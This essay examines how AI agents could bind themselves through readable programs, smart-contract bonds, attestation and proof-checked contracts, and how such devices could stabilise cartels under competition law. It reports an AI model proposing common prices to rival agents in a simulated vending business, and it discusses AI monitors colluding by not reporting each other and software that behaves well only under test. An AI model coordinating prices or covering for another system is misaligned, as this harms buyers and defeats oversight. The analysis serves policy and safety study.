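# AI commitment devices and competition law: telling useful cooperation from collusion

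## Why cartels cannot use contracts, and why AI agents might not need them

A commitment device guarantees a party's future action, or penalizes the party for departing from it, in a way others can check. A signed contract is a common example, because a court can enforce it. Another is a deposit that its owner loses on breach. Such devices matter because much useful cooperation never happens when the parties can't make believable promises. For example, two firms may forgo a joint project because each fears the other will take the results for itself.

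AI agents, meaning AI systems that set prices, buy or negotiate for a person or a firm, face the same problem but may be better able to solve it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself so that going back on its word is impossible or expensive. The commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. For example, an AI system could commit to erasing confidential information after use, which no person can reliably promise to do. Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect people to build systems that can make credible commitments, and they call this ability "dual-use" because it makes threats as credible as offers.

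Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) matters here because of cartels, which are groups of competitors that agree to fix prices, limit output, divide markets or rig bids. Cartels also depend on promises, and the law relies on those promises not being credible. An AI agent that can make any promise credible can do the same for a promise to fix prices.

### Five sellers and one price

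Suppose a market has five identical sellers. Each can make the product for 10 a unit and could supply the whole market alone, and buyers go to whoever is cheapest. At a price of *p*, buyers want 30 − *p* units per period, so the sellers' joint profit is (*p* − 10)(30 − *p*). This is largest at a price of 20, where they sell ten units and earn 100 in total, the same as a monopolist would, or 20 each. Under competition, the price falls to 10 and profit to zero.

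Buyers lose more from the high price than the sellers gain. Raising the price from 10 to 20 costs buyers 150 per period, of which the sellers collect 100. The other 50 is lost because the sellers no longer make ten units that buyers valued above the cost of making them.

Now suppose the five promise one another to charge 20, and each then sets its price in secret, once. One of them considers 19. Its profit depends on what the others do:

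| | The other four charge 20 | One of the other four charges 19 |
|---|---|---|
| It charges 20 | 20 | 0 |
| It charges 19 | 99 | 49.50 |

Cutting the price earns a seller more in both columns, and it still does if more of the others cut. But if all five cut, they split 99 and earn 19.80 each, less than the 20 they would have earned by keeping the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them do worse when everyone defects. A seller that undercuts the others by only a cent takes almost the full 100. Once everyone charges 19, each seller has the same reason to cut to 18, and so on until the price falls to cost.

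A cartel member that cheats takes nearly the whole monopoly profit for one period if it has the capacity to serve every customer (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006, *What Determines Cartel Success?*). Cheating gains less in most real markets, because products differ and some customers don't switch sellers, but it is still tempting. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011), in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, ran a laboratory market with two sellers of differing products. Each seller earned 180 a round at the best joint price and 100 under competition. A seller that undercut the joint price by the most profitable amount earned 296, while the other earned 20.

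Real sellers also meet repeatedly in the same market, so cheating now can reduce their later profits. In the five-seller market, a seller that cheats gains up to 80 now but gives up 20 in every later period if the others respond by competing. A patient seller may decide that cheating isn't worth it. A cartel can therefore survive without contracts, but keeping it together takes effort.

### The four tasks of a cartel

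Members of a cartel have to agree on terms, watch for cheating, punish it, and stay hidden. Economic theory deals mostly with cheating and its punishment, but case files show how much work goes into agreeing on terms and staying hidden.

Agreeing on terms is easy when five sellers offer an identical product, but hard in nearly every other market. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) reviews about 20 European Commission cases, including a carbon and graphite products cartel that priced electrical brushes by formula. Members charged for the volume of material, added amounts for screws, springs and grooves, and then multiplied the total by one coefficient for currency and another for quantity. Almost all of the cartels also had to divide up sales, by setting quotas or by allotting customers or territories, and they commonly fixed market shares at the level of the preceding few years.

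A cartel in graphite electrodes, which are used to make steel, shows why members have to watch one another so closely. Its members had agreed, for example, to charge 10 percent more for a 28-inch electrode than for the standard 24-inch one, and 40 percent more for a 30-inch one. Then one member, Showa Denko, brought out a 28.75-inch electrode at the 28-inch price. When the market leaders, who regarded this as cheating, told it to charge the 30-inch price or withdraw the product, Showa Denko withdrew it.

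The textbook punishment is a harsher one, a price war in which everyone goes back to competing for a while. A price war also hurts the punishers, and a cartel that cannot see its members' sales may start one by mistaking a drop in demand for cheating. Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels therefore invest in monitoring, through joint sales agencies or regular reports to one another or to a third party.

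Cartels must also hide from enforcers, and *The Firm as Cartel Manager* (Hovenkamp and Leslie, 2011) notes that price fixers go to great lengths to do so. Secrecy makes their other tasks harder, because the meetings and sales reports that help members trust each other are also evidence an investigator may find.

High prices attract new competitors, and none of the four tasks keeps them out. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that new entrants and bargaining trouble among members break up more cartels than cheating does. Across a wide range of studies, they put the median life of a cartel at five to six years, though many end within a year and some last decades. Prosecutors in effect chose some of the samples. Perfectly reliable promises would stop the cheating, but entry or bargaining trouble could still break up a cartel.

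### Promises no court will enforce

An ordinary business would use a contract to deter cheating. The five sellers could sign one requiring anyone who charges less than 20 to pay the others 90. Undercutting would then earn at most 100 − 90 = 10, compared with 20 for keeping the promise. Any penalty above 80 would remove the incentive to undercut, as long as someone enforced it.

Under competition law, courts will not enforce a cartel's contract. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms, and looser "concerted practices", whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its second paragraph makes prohibited agreements "automatically void", so a seller that sued for its 90 would lose and reveal its own violation to the authorities. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy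 in restraint of trade. A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

Bigoni and colleagues note that without a court, a cartel agreement has to be self-enforcing. Each member must prefer keeping it to breaking it, and must trust that the others do too. Competition law undermines that trust. Fines increase what a member loses if a partner reports the cartel, and leniency, which spares a member that reports, gives every partner a reason to do so. In the experiment, when the first to report got immunity, a high fine deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of detecting them on its own, because players feared their partners would report them.

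Austria shows what cartels do when they can use contracts. Until the country joined the European Union in 1995, firms there could register a cartel and enforce it through arbitration or in court. *Registered cartels in Austria* (Fink, Schmidt-Dengler and colleagues, 2017) examines 80 registered agreements that were purely between competitors. Cartels with sales quotas had their members report regularly and compensate one another for departures from the quota. Almost three quarters of all the agreements specified some punishment for breach. However, Austrian law forbade penalties for leaving a cartel and limited the notice period to six months. In the United States, the National Industrial Recovery Act made cartels lawful from 1933 to 1935, but courts would not enforce their terms.

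The evidence that the right to sue stabilized cartels is less clear than the theory suggests. *Der Fall des Kabelherstellerkartells* (Hahn and Normann, 2001) reports that German makers of power cables signed their first cartel contract in 1901 and fought several price wars before 1945, although their agreements were legally enforceable throughout. After 1945 the cartel was fairly stable despite a general ban. This is one industry, and much else changed in Germany in those years, but the case is a reason not to treat a contract as a perfect commitment. Lawsuits take time, a judge may cut the penalty (as Austrian judges could), and a member may decide that cheating is worth the consequences. A device that carried out the promise automatically would have none of these weaknesses, so the record of legal cartels may understate what such a device could do.

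### Explicit and tacit collusion

Everything so far concerns explicit collusion, in which firms communicate and agree. Firms can also collude tacitly, without communicating. One of the five sellers raises its price to 20, the others notice and do the same, and each realizes that if it cut its price, the rest would too. The price stays at 20, and buyers are as badly off as under a cartel.

Economists and courts define collusion differently. Chassang and Ortner (2022) explain in *Regulating Collusion* that, under a common definition in economics, firms collude when they keep prices above the competitive level by later rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts, whether or not they agreed to do so. Courts require an agreement, so tacit collusion meets the economic definition but may be lawful. Judge Richard Posner observed in a 2010 case that Section 1 does not oblige sellers to compete; it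 "just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete". Judge Stephen Breyer did not think tacitly collusive pricing desirable, but could see no workable remedy, because a court can hardly order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors will react.

This gap was tolerable partly because people seem to be poor at tacit collusion. Bigoni's players each faced only one rival and ran no legal risk by colluding tacitly, but they failed to do it. Harrington draws a similar inference from real cartels. Their members met frequently and risked discovery every time, so presumably the meetings earned them more than tacit collusion would have.

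Neither reason has to hold for software. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, argues that the law tolerates some collusion only because it is unavoidable or impossible to verify in practice, not because it is benign, and that this assumption fails for AI agents. The argument is good to the extent that the agents' behavior can be verified, but verification may be limited. Chassang and Ortner cite Volkswagen's emissions software, which kept emissions low during tests but not in normal driving.

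### What changes when the parties are AI agents

AI agents might be able to bind themselves without a court. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that agents may be able to condition their behaviour on each other's source code, a kind of commitment that humans lack. In a program equilibrium, where each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs, cooperation can be stable even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Article 101(2) would not prevent this, because declaring a contract void withholds a court's help, which these agents would not be seeking. However, Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications.

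AI agents have already shown some willingness to agree on terms. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run a simulated vending business, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common price levels to rival agents. The model later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). But a proposal isn't binding, and stable collusion also requires strong monitoring and credible punishment, two conditions that *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) carries over from human cartels to AI systems. A commitment device could supply both the monitoring and the punishment.

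Whether the vending episode counts as collusion depends on the definition. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, which plainly covers it. Their definition is much wider than the legal one. It does not require intent, which is hard to ascribe to a basic trading algorithm, or an existing law that forbids the conduct. It covers both explicit and tacit collusion, a distinction that may break down when agents communicate in ways quite unlike ours. It also covers agents with no reason to compete, such as an AI system that is supposed to check another's work and quietly lets it through, which is outside the scope of competition law.

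The definition is broad, but it leaves open who judges what is "unwanted", and the payoffs of the game cannot settle that. The same game could describe five AI developers who promise to hold back a new capability until it has passed safety tests. Each may gain by breaking the promise while the others keep it, and all may be worse off if everyone breaks it. On its face, this is also an agreement among competitors to limit what reaches the market. A device that could hold the developers to their promise could also hold the five sellers to a price of 20. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took up this problem in November, discussing whether the law should treat an agreement among competing AI firms to slow the rollout of new capabilities for safety as ordinary cooperation or as something that needs special protection.

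Competition law's most important assumptions about cartels are that the members cannot bind one another and have good reason to distrust each other. Do binding commitments between AI agents undo these assumptions? And can courts, authorities or the firms themselves tell useful commitments from harmful ones when the same mechanism enforces both?

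## How AI agents could bind themselves

Suppose a supplier's AI agent promises a customer's agent that it will ship 100 parts by Friday if payment arrives on Monday. This is a conditional commitment, a binding promise to act in a certain way if the other party does its part. To rely on the promise, the customer's agent must be able to read it, and the terms must be exact enough to determine whether the supplier kept it. The customer's agent also needs proof that the promise governs the software that will handle the order, because the supplier could display one program and run another. Finally, there must be a mechanism that prevents the supplier from breaking the promise or penalizes it for doing so.

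Game theorists have mostly studied commitments that other agents can read in an agent's code. They assume that the code an agent shows is the code it runs, and ask what agents could then achieve. Engineers have been trying to make that assumption true.

### Programs that read each other

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other loses 1. When they play once, both defect.

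In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other program's text as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) write this condition for player 1 as *U*₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ *U*₁(π, π₂) for every program π that player 1 could submit, where *U*₁ is player 1's payoff after the programs run. The condition for player 2 is analogous.

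The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they match character for character, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player earns 2. If one player switches to any other program, such as one that always defects, the texts no longer match, so the other player's CliqueBot defects and the switcher earns at most 0. Two selfish players therefore cooperate in a game they play only once, because neither can defect without making the other defect too.

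Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium. A player facing a program that always defects can do no better than submit the same program.

CliqueBot is also far too strict for practical use. Barasz and colleagues point out that two CliqueBots that encode programs differently would defect against each other, even though they follow the same rule. A one-line software update would have the same effect. A list of approved programs helps a little, but someone has to decide in advance which programs to include.

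A program can also run the other program and see what it does. If both programs try this naively, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studies programs that run their opponents without getting stuck in this loop. It finds them relatively robust because they treat opponents that act the same way alike, however those opponents' code is written.

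### Cooperation by proof

FairBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues analyze, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, since it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. For any statement P, if a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

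Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other cooperates, and its code would make it cooperate. So P would be true.
2. Step 1 uses nothing but the two programs' code, so the system can prove it. That is, the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
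4. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's proof justifies step 3, which turns an "if" into a fact, by using a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof to establish that L is provable, then combine this with L to prove P. By step 2, P is then true. So the system can prove that if L is provable, then P. This statement is L, so L has a proof, and P follows. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the theorem as a strengthening of the self-reference behind Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

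Neither FairBot has to wait for the other to go first, because each looks for a proof about what their fixed source code will do, and that proof exists whether or not anyone has run the programs.

FairBot can also cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and in many cases with versions that use a different formal system, so two firms would not need the same software vendor. For a selfish player, FairBot's drawback is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gives up the payoff of 3 it could have had by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a second test: it cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against programs that always cooperate.

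Real programs can't search forever. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) analyze DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. If *k* is too small, DUPOC finds no proof and defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that two copies cooperate with each other once *k* is large enough.

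Critch and colleagues also examine the mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds proof of defection. It sounds like the friendlier rule. But the argument that makes two DUPOCs cooperate makes two CUPODs defect, because it works equally well with the actions exchanged. The table gives the payoff to the program in each row when *k* is large, using match-ups that Duclaux and colleagues worked out:

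| | Against constant cooperator | Against constant defector | Against DUPOC | Against CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Constant defector | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DUPOC | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| CUPOD | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by showing that when DUPOC plays against CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. How friendly a rule sounds is evidently a poor guide to how it behaves once other programs can read it.

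None of this is ready to deploy. DUPOC, as Critch and colleagues write it, checks every string of characters in alphabetical order until it finds a proof. Duclaux and colleagues call such searches finite but computationally impractical, and work out the outcomes by reasoning about the programs instead of running them.

### What commitment can sustain

Readable programs can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Critch and colleagues credit the general results to Tennenholtz and to *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, which Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet published in 2010. The four had mainly human institutions in mind, and their examples include price competition and legal contracts.

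Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, state that conditional commitments in a single round can sustain any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of actions, or a random choice among several combinations, produces them. They are individually rational if every player gets at least what it could secure with all the others working against it.

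To sustain such payoffs, each program carries out its part of an agreed plan if the other programs do the same. If one player submits a different program, the others act to keep that player's payoff low. Repeated games allow a similar range of outcomes, but only when players care enough about the future. With programs, one round is enough because the punishment is already in the code when a player decides whether to deviate.

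In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player can always secure 0 by defecting. The theorem therefore covers payoffs of 2 each, 0 each, and unequal splits such as 2.5 for one player and 0.5 for the other. The programs reach this unequal split by choosing with equal probability between mutual cooperation and letting the first player alone defect. For the five sellers described earlier, who could earn 100 together at a price of 20, the theorem covers profits of 20 each, 60 for one seller and 10 for each of the others, and the zero profits of competition.

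So commitment makes nearly any outcome possible, but the sellers would still have to bargain over which one to write into their programs. The theorem also covers only the players' payoffs, and the sellers' customers aren't players because they don't submit programs.

### How much the agents must see

Few firms will hand a rival their complete code. A firm might let others query its model while keeping the weights secret, or reveal only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent, which is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. If every opponent produces the same belief, the belief carries no information and the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If the belief always identifies the exact program, the game is the same as Tennenholtz's. Between these extremes, a program cooperates when it assigns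 a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with under full information, so a higher α makes it more cautious.

They tried this with eight short programs, including the four in the table. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, and raised it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step they computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which higher-earning programs became more common.

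Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With signals based on how programs behave, and α (the programs' level of caution) at 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With α at 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. Greater transparency increased cooperation at every level of caution tested, except in some narrow bands at low transparency where populations cycled without settling.

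The match-ups behind these results are about as certain as mathematics gets, because Duclaux and colleagues wrote them in Lean, a language that lets a small program check every step of a proof. Anthropic's Claude models produced most of the 159,000 lines. A few match-ups depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. The exact thresholds deserve less weight because they come from simulations of eight toy programs playing one game. These simulations also assume an answer to the unsolved question. If the opposite answer is correct, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single clean threshold.

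Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another, where "cooperation" means that neither system reports the other. They present their finding as a reason to control what such agents can learn about each other.

### What language models do with readable code

Most of today's AI agents run on neural networks, and nobody can tell what an agent has committed to by reading billions of numerical weights. Lin and colleagues note that feeding one network's weights into another would not help either, because the receiving network has no clear way to interpret them. But a language model can write a short program, show it to the other side and let the program act on its behalf. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models read and write such programs.

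For the reading test, researchers showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. It was still right 84 percent of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with random strings, so it wasn't simply recognizing famous strategies by name. Even so, a model that misjudges about one program in eight is a weak basis for a binding agreement. The models also did worse on programs that involve chance.

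In the writing test, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for two games and revised them over ten rounds, seeing the opponent's previous program each time. Some agents were told to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where that would help. A second language model judged the programs and found that only the deceptive agents used feints (code designed to mislead its reader) with any frequency. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents, and the other types exploited the cooperative agents only moderately.

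When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated longer competition among the three types, the outcome depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a grid-based coin-collecting game, plain payoff maximizers took over.

These experiments are weaker evidence about commitment than they might seem. Each program played ten rounds against the same opponent, so the cooperation could have come from ordinary reciprocity. Programs written in the first round of writing inspected the opponent's code most, while later ones did so much less and relied on the history of play instead. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at reading code.

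### Money held by a smart contract

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. The supplier from the opening example could deposit 5,000 euros in one, with code that pays the customer if the parts are late. This kind of deposit is called a bond. The supplier then can't block the payout unless the code allows it, and the customer doesn't have to sue.

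A bond deters a breach only if it is worth more than the supplier would gain from the breach. Among the five sellers, deterring a breach would take a bond of more than 80. Larger sums are possible. Sun, Crapis and colleagues report in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that blockchain devices already coordinate algorithmic agents with stakes ranging from several million to billions of dollars, although the paper also uses these cases to illustrate security problems.

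The weak point is finding out whether the parts arrived. A smart contract can use only data already on the blockchain, so another system, called an oracle, has to bring in outside facts. Often several computers fetch the same information separately and combine their answers. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that an oracle can establish that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is right. Similarly, an oracle could read a seller's list price every minute and still miss a discount given privately to a customer.

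Blockchains are also public by default, and most firms don't want to publish their contracts. *zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) proposes a way to keep the terms secret and applies it to rental deposits. The landlord and tenant place a cryptographic fingerprint of their agreement on the blockchain and lock up the money. When the tenancy ends, an evaluator enters the relevant facts into a program on protected hardware, which calculates how much each should get. The blockchain releases the money once it has proof that the calculation followed the agreement, and the proof doesn't reveal the terms. However, if the evaluator enters false facts about the apartment, the protocol will pay the wrong person.

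### Proof of which program is running

A bond gives the supplier a reason to keep its promise, but does not show what software the supplier is using. This matters because Duclaux and colleagues also prove that readable code adds nothing if each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. The stable outcomes are then those of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect.

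Testing the program from outside is a limited remedy, because a program that can detect when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's emissions software could, can pass every test and defect later.

Attestation can reveal when an agent runs a different program from the one the other party inspected. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operating system cannot inspect or alter. The hardware then signs a statement linking the output to the exact code that produced it. The other party compares this statement with the code it inspected, and a substitute program won't match. Allen and colleagues report that, on Nvidia's hardware, running in this environment slows a language model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7 percent, and larger models hardly at all.

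The parties still have to trust the manufacturer, which could issue valid attestations for a fake environment. They must also trust whoever has physical access to the machine, since these environments protect mainly against software attacks. An attack called TEE.Fail, for example, taps the connection to the computer's memory. Two firms that distrust each other would therefore be unwise to let either one host the machine. Software attacks have also worked, such as one that used a processor flaw known as ÆPIC Leak to extract secrets and forge attestations.

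Even a perfect attestation only identifies a program. If that program is a large neural network, the other party knows which weights are running but may be unable to predict how it will behave. Attestation also does not rule out a second program that sells the same goods through another channel.

A zero-knowledge proof gives a related assurance through mathematics instead of hardware, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. It shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A firm could publish a fingerprint of its pricing model, keep the model secret, and later prove that a particular price came from that model. However, Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which such a proof took about a minute for networks of only 18 million parameters, and they consider the computation prohibitive for the largest language models. Simple statements, such as that a person's credit score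 is above 700, are more practical to prove.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also verify what an agent calculated without ensuring that it acts on the result. For example, a firm can prove that its model produced a price of 20 and then charge 19. To prevent this, the system that carries out the agent's actions has to block any action that lacks a matching proof.

### Contracts that block the breach

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system along these lines. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the passport only to the designated consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The family's 300-euro payment to the agency sits in escrow, separate from the travel budget. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the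 family gets the 300 euros back.

The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the escrow and controls every tool the agent can use. To book a hotel, the agent has to submit a proof that the booking will keep all the clauses true, whatever response the hotel's system returns. The Airlock works out the statement that needs proof, checks the agent's proof, and makes the booking only if the proof is valid. This leaves the untrusted agent to find the proof, which may be hard, while the Airlock only has to check it, which is easy.

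Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an untrustworthy agent. It first tries to book a hotel that pays it a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so no proof is possible. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 because the first answer is on record. It then books a different hotel, rated 8, for 900 euros. An email instructs it to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks this. The Airlock also blocks the agent's attempt to claim its payment before the visa has come through. Once the bookings and the visa are in place, the Airlock releases the 300-euro payment without asking the family.

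The Airlock prevents these breaches, whereas a bond would have punished them afterwards. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout for any agent, including a malicious one. The guarantee requires the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does to be correct. If the description of the booking tool omits a fee, for example, the Airlock's records could show 2,000 euros while the family pays more. The parties verify the Airlock by attestation, so the guarantee is also subject to the weaknesses of attestation.

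The rating clause depends on a judgment that can't be reduced to a formula. The parties therefore choose an AI model and a prompt in advance and treat the model's answer as final. A hotel could write its description to get a favorable answer from that model.

The clauses may also leave something out. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring that the dates match, so the agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. Ordinary contracts have the same problem, but a judge can consider what the parties meant, while the Airlock checks only the written clauses.

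So far the design covers only one agent under one contract, not two agents whose promises depend on each other, as in program equilibrium. Ciliberto and colleagues also leave open whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough, and with little enough computation, for everyday use.

If those problems are solved, the same tools will work for any agreement that users can write down precisely. The Airlock would enforce a minimum price of 20 in the same way as the family's spending limit of 2,000 euros. A smart contract that pays out when parts arrive late could also pay out when a seller charges 19, which is below that minimum. In FairBot's code, "cooperate" is only a label for one of two actions, and that action could be sharing research or refusing to undercut a rival.

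Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement can benefit its parties while harming others, and suggest that certain contracts might need extra approval or disclosure. But someone outside the system would have to decide which ones, because a proof checker handles a delivery deadline and a price floor the same way, as inequalities that limit a date or a price.

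## What binding commitments do to cartel stability

Even without a commitment device, the five sellers can hold their price at 20 if each cares enough about future profits. Economists measure this with the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much a firm values next period's profit relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a seller values a profit of 20 next period as much as a profit of 18 this period.

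### How patient the sellers must be

Suppose the five see one another's prices at the end of each period, and go back to competing for good as soon as anyone cheats. A seller that keeps the agreement earns 20 in every period, which is worth this much today:

20 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 20 / (1 − δ)

A seller that undercuts the others by a cent earns almost 100 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement pays if 20 / (1 − δ) is at least 100, so δ must be at least 0.8. For *n* equal sellers, the condition is δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

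Cheating is more profitable if the others are slow to find out. If they respond only after *k* periods, the cheater collects 100 in each of those periods, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With five sellers and a delay of three periods, δ must be at least 0.93.

Most firms could meet these conditions easily. In a 2022 lecture at MIT, the economist Glenn Ellison pointed out that 100 sellers would need a δ of only 0.99, which is a reasonable figure for a month. This implies that 100 firms could sustain the monopoly price even if they learned of every price cut a month late, which hardly anyone believes. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, five sellers could sustain that price even if cheating went undetected for four and a half years.

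The condition is harder to meet when sales are rare. Ellison gives the example of fighter jets, which a government might order once every 15 years. At 5 percent interest, δ from one order to the next is about 0.48, which is too low to sustain collusion even between two sellers. In most other markets, something besides impatience must be making collusion difficult. Ellison thinks the main reason is probably that firms can't tell when a rival has cheated.

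### Secret price cuts and price wars

George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that secret discounts undermine cartels. Members agree to restrict output, and then one of them quietly gives a customer a discount. The others eventually notice, a price war follows, and any new agreement fails in the same way. Large customers make this worse, because a single discount can win much of the market. Stigler thought that fixing market shares was "probably the most efficient of all methods of combating secret price reductions", since a member that sells more than its share arouses suspicion whatever prices it quotes. Levenstein and Suslow found in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) that 80 percent of 81 international cartels assigned territories or customers to their members, which also makes poaching easier to spot.

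In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter interpreted price wars differently. In the simplified version of their model that Ellison teaches, each seller sees only its own sales, and in some periods no customer orders anything. A seller with no orders can't tell whether there were no customers or a rival took them all. Whenever a seller gets no orders, they all price at cost for a fixed number of periods and then return to the monopoly price. Nobody actually cheats, and everyone knows that the price war started by chance. They still have to fight it, because if they called it off, a seller could cheat safely the next time.

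Deterring cheating with price wars costs a cartel much of its profit. Suppose the five sellers have a δ of 0.95 and a one-in-ten chance of receiving no orders in any given period. The shortest price war that deters cheating lasts 11 periods, and the sellers spend about half their time in price wars. The agreement is worth about 198 to each of them, compared with 360 if they could see one another's prices. If the chance of no orders is one in five or higher, no price war of this kind is long enough to hold the price at 20.

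A device that reported prices truthfully but couldn't punish anyone would thus be very valuable to these sellers. Lin William Cong and Zhiguo He saw this risk in blockchains, writing in a 2017 draft that "greater information distribution may foster collusion which hurts competition" (quoted in Schrepel 2019, *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*). Schrepel adds that cartel members might catch a cheater even if the shared record hides individual prices, because the cheater's sales would jump.

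### Adding a device

Now suppose each seller's software blocks any price below 20, provided that all five have verifiably installed the same block. The condition on δ disappears because a seller can no longer cheat and only has to decide whether to install the block. If it refuses, all five compete and it earns nothing, whereas installing the block earns it 20, so even a seller that places no value on future profits will install it. The block has to depend on all five taking part, because a seller that stayed out while the others were bound could charge 19.99 and take the whole market.

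Sellers who post a bond can still cheat, but they forfeit the bond if they do. A bond of 80 cancels the gain from one period of cheating, so it deters cheating even when sellers place no value on future profits (δ = 0). More patient sellers can post less, because a cheater also loses its future profits from the cartel. A bond of 60 is enough at δ = 0.5, and a bond of 20 is enough at δ = 0.75.

The table shows what cartels of different sizes need if the monopoly profit is always 100 in total:

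| Sellers | Lowest δ if the others respond after one period | Lowest δ if they respond after three | Bond per seller if δ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 80 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.997 | 99 |

With a reliable device, the bond never exceeds 100, but in a large cartel it is large relative to each seller's profit. With 100 sellers, each would earn 1 per period and have to tie up 99. An unreliable device requires a larger bond. If it catches only half of all cheating, sellers with a δ of 0 need a bond of 160. If it takes three periods to notice cheating, the bond may have to be as high as 240.

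Schrepel describes a similar scheme, in which four companies each pay ten tokens into a smart contract. The contract redistributes the tokens according to how each company behaves, and a company that breaks the agreement has to pay in more.

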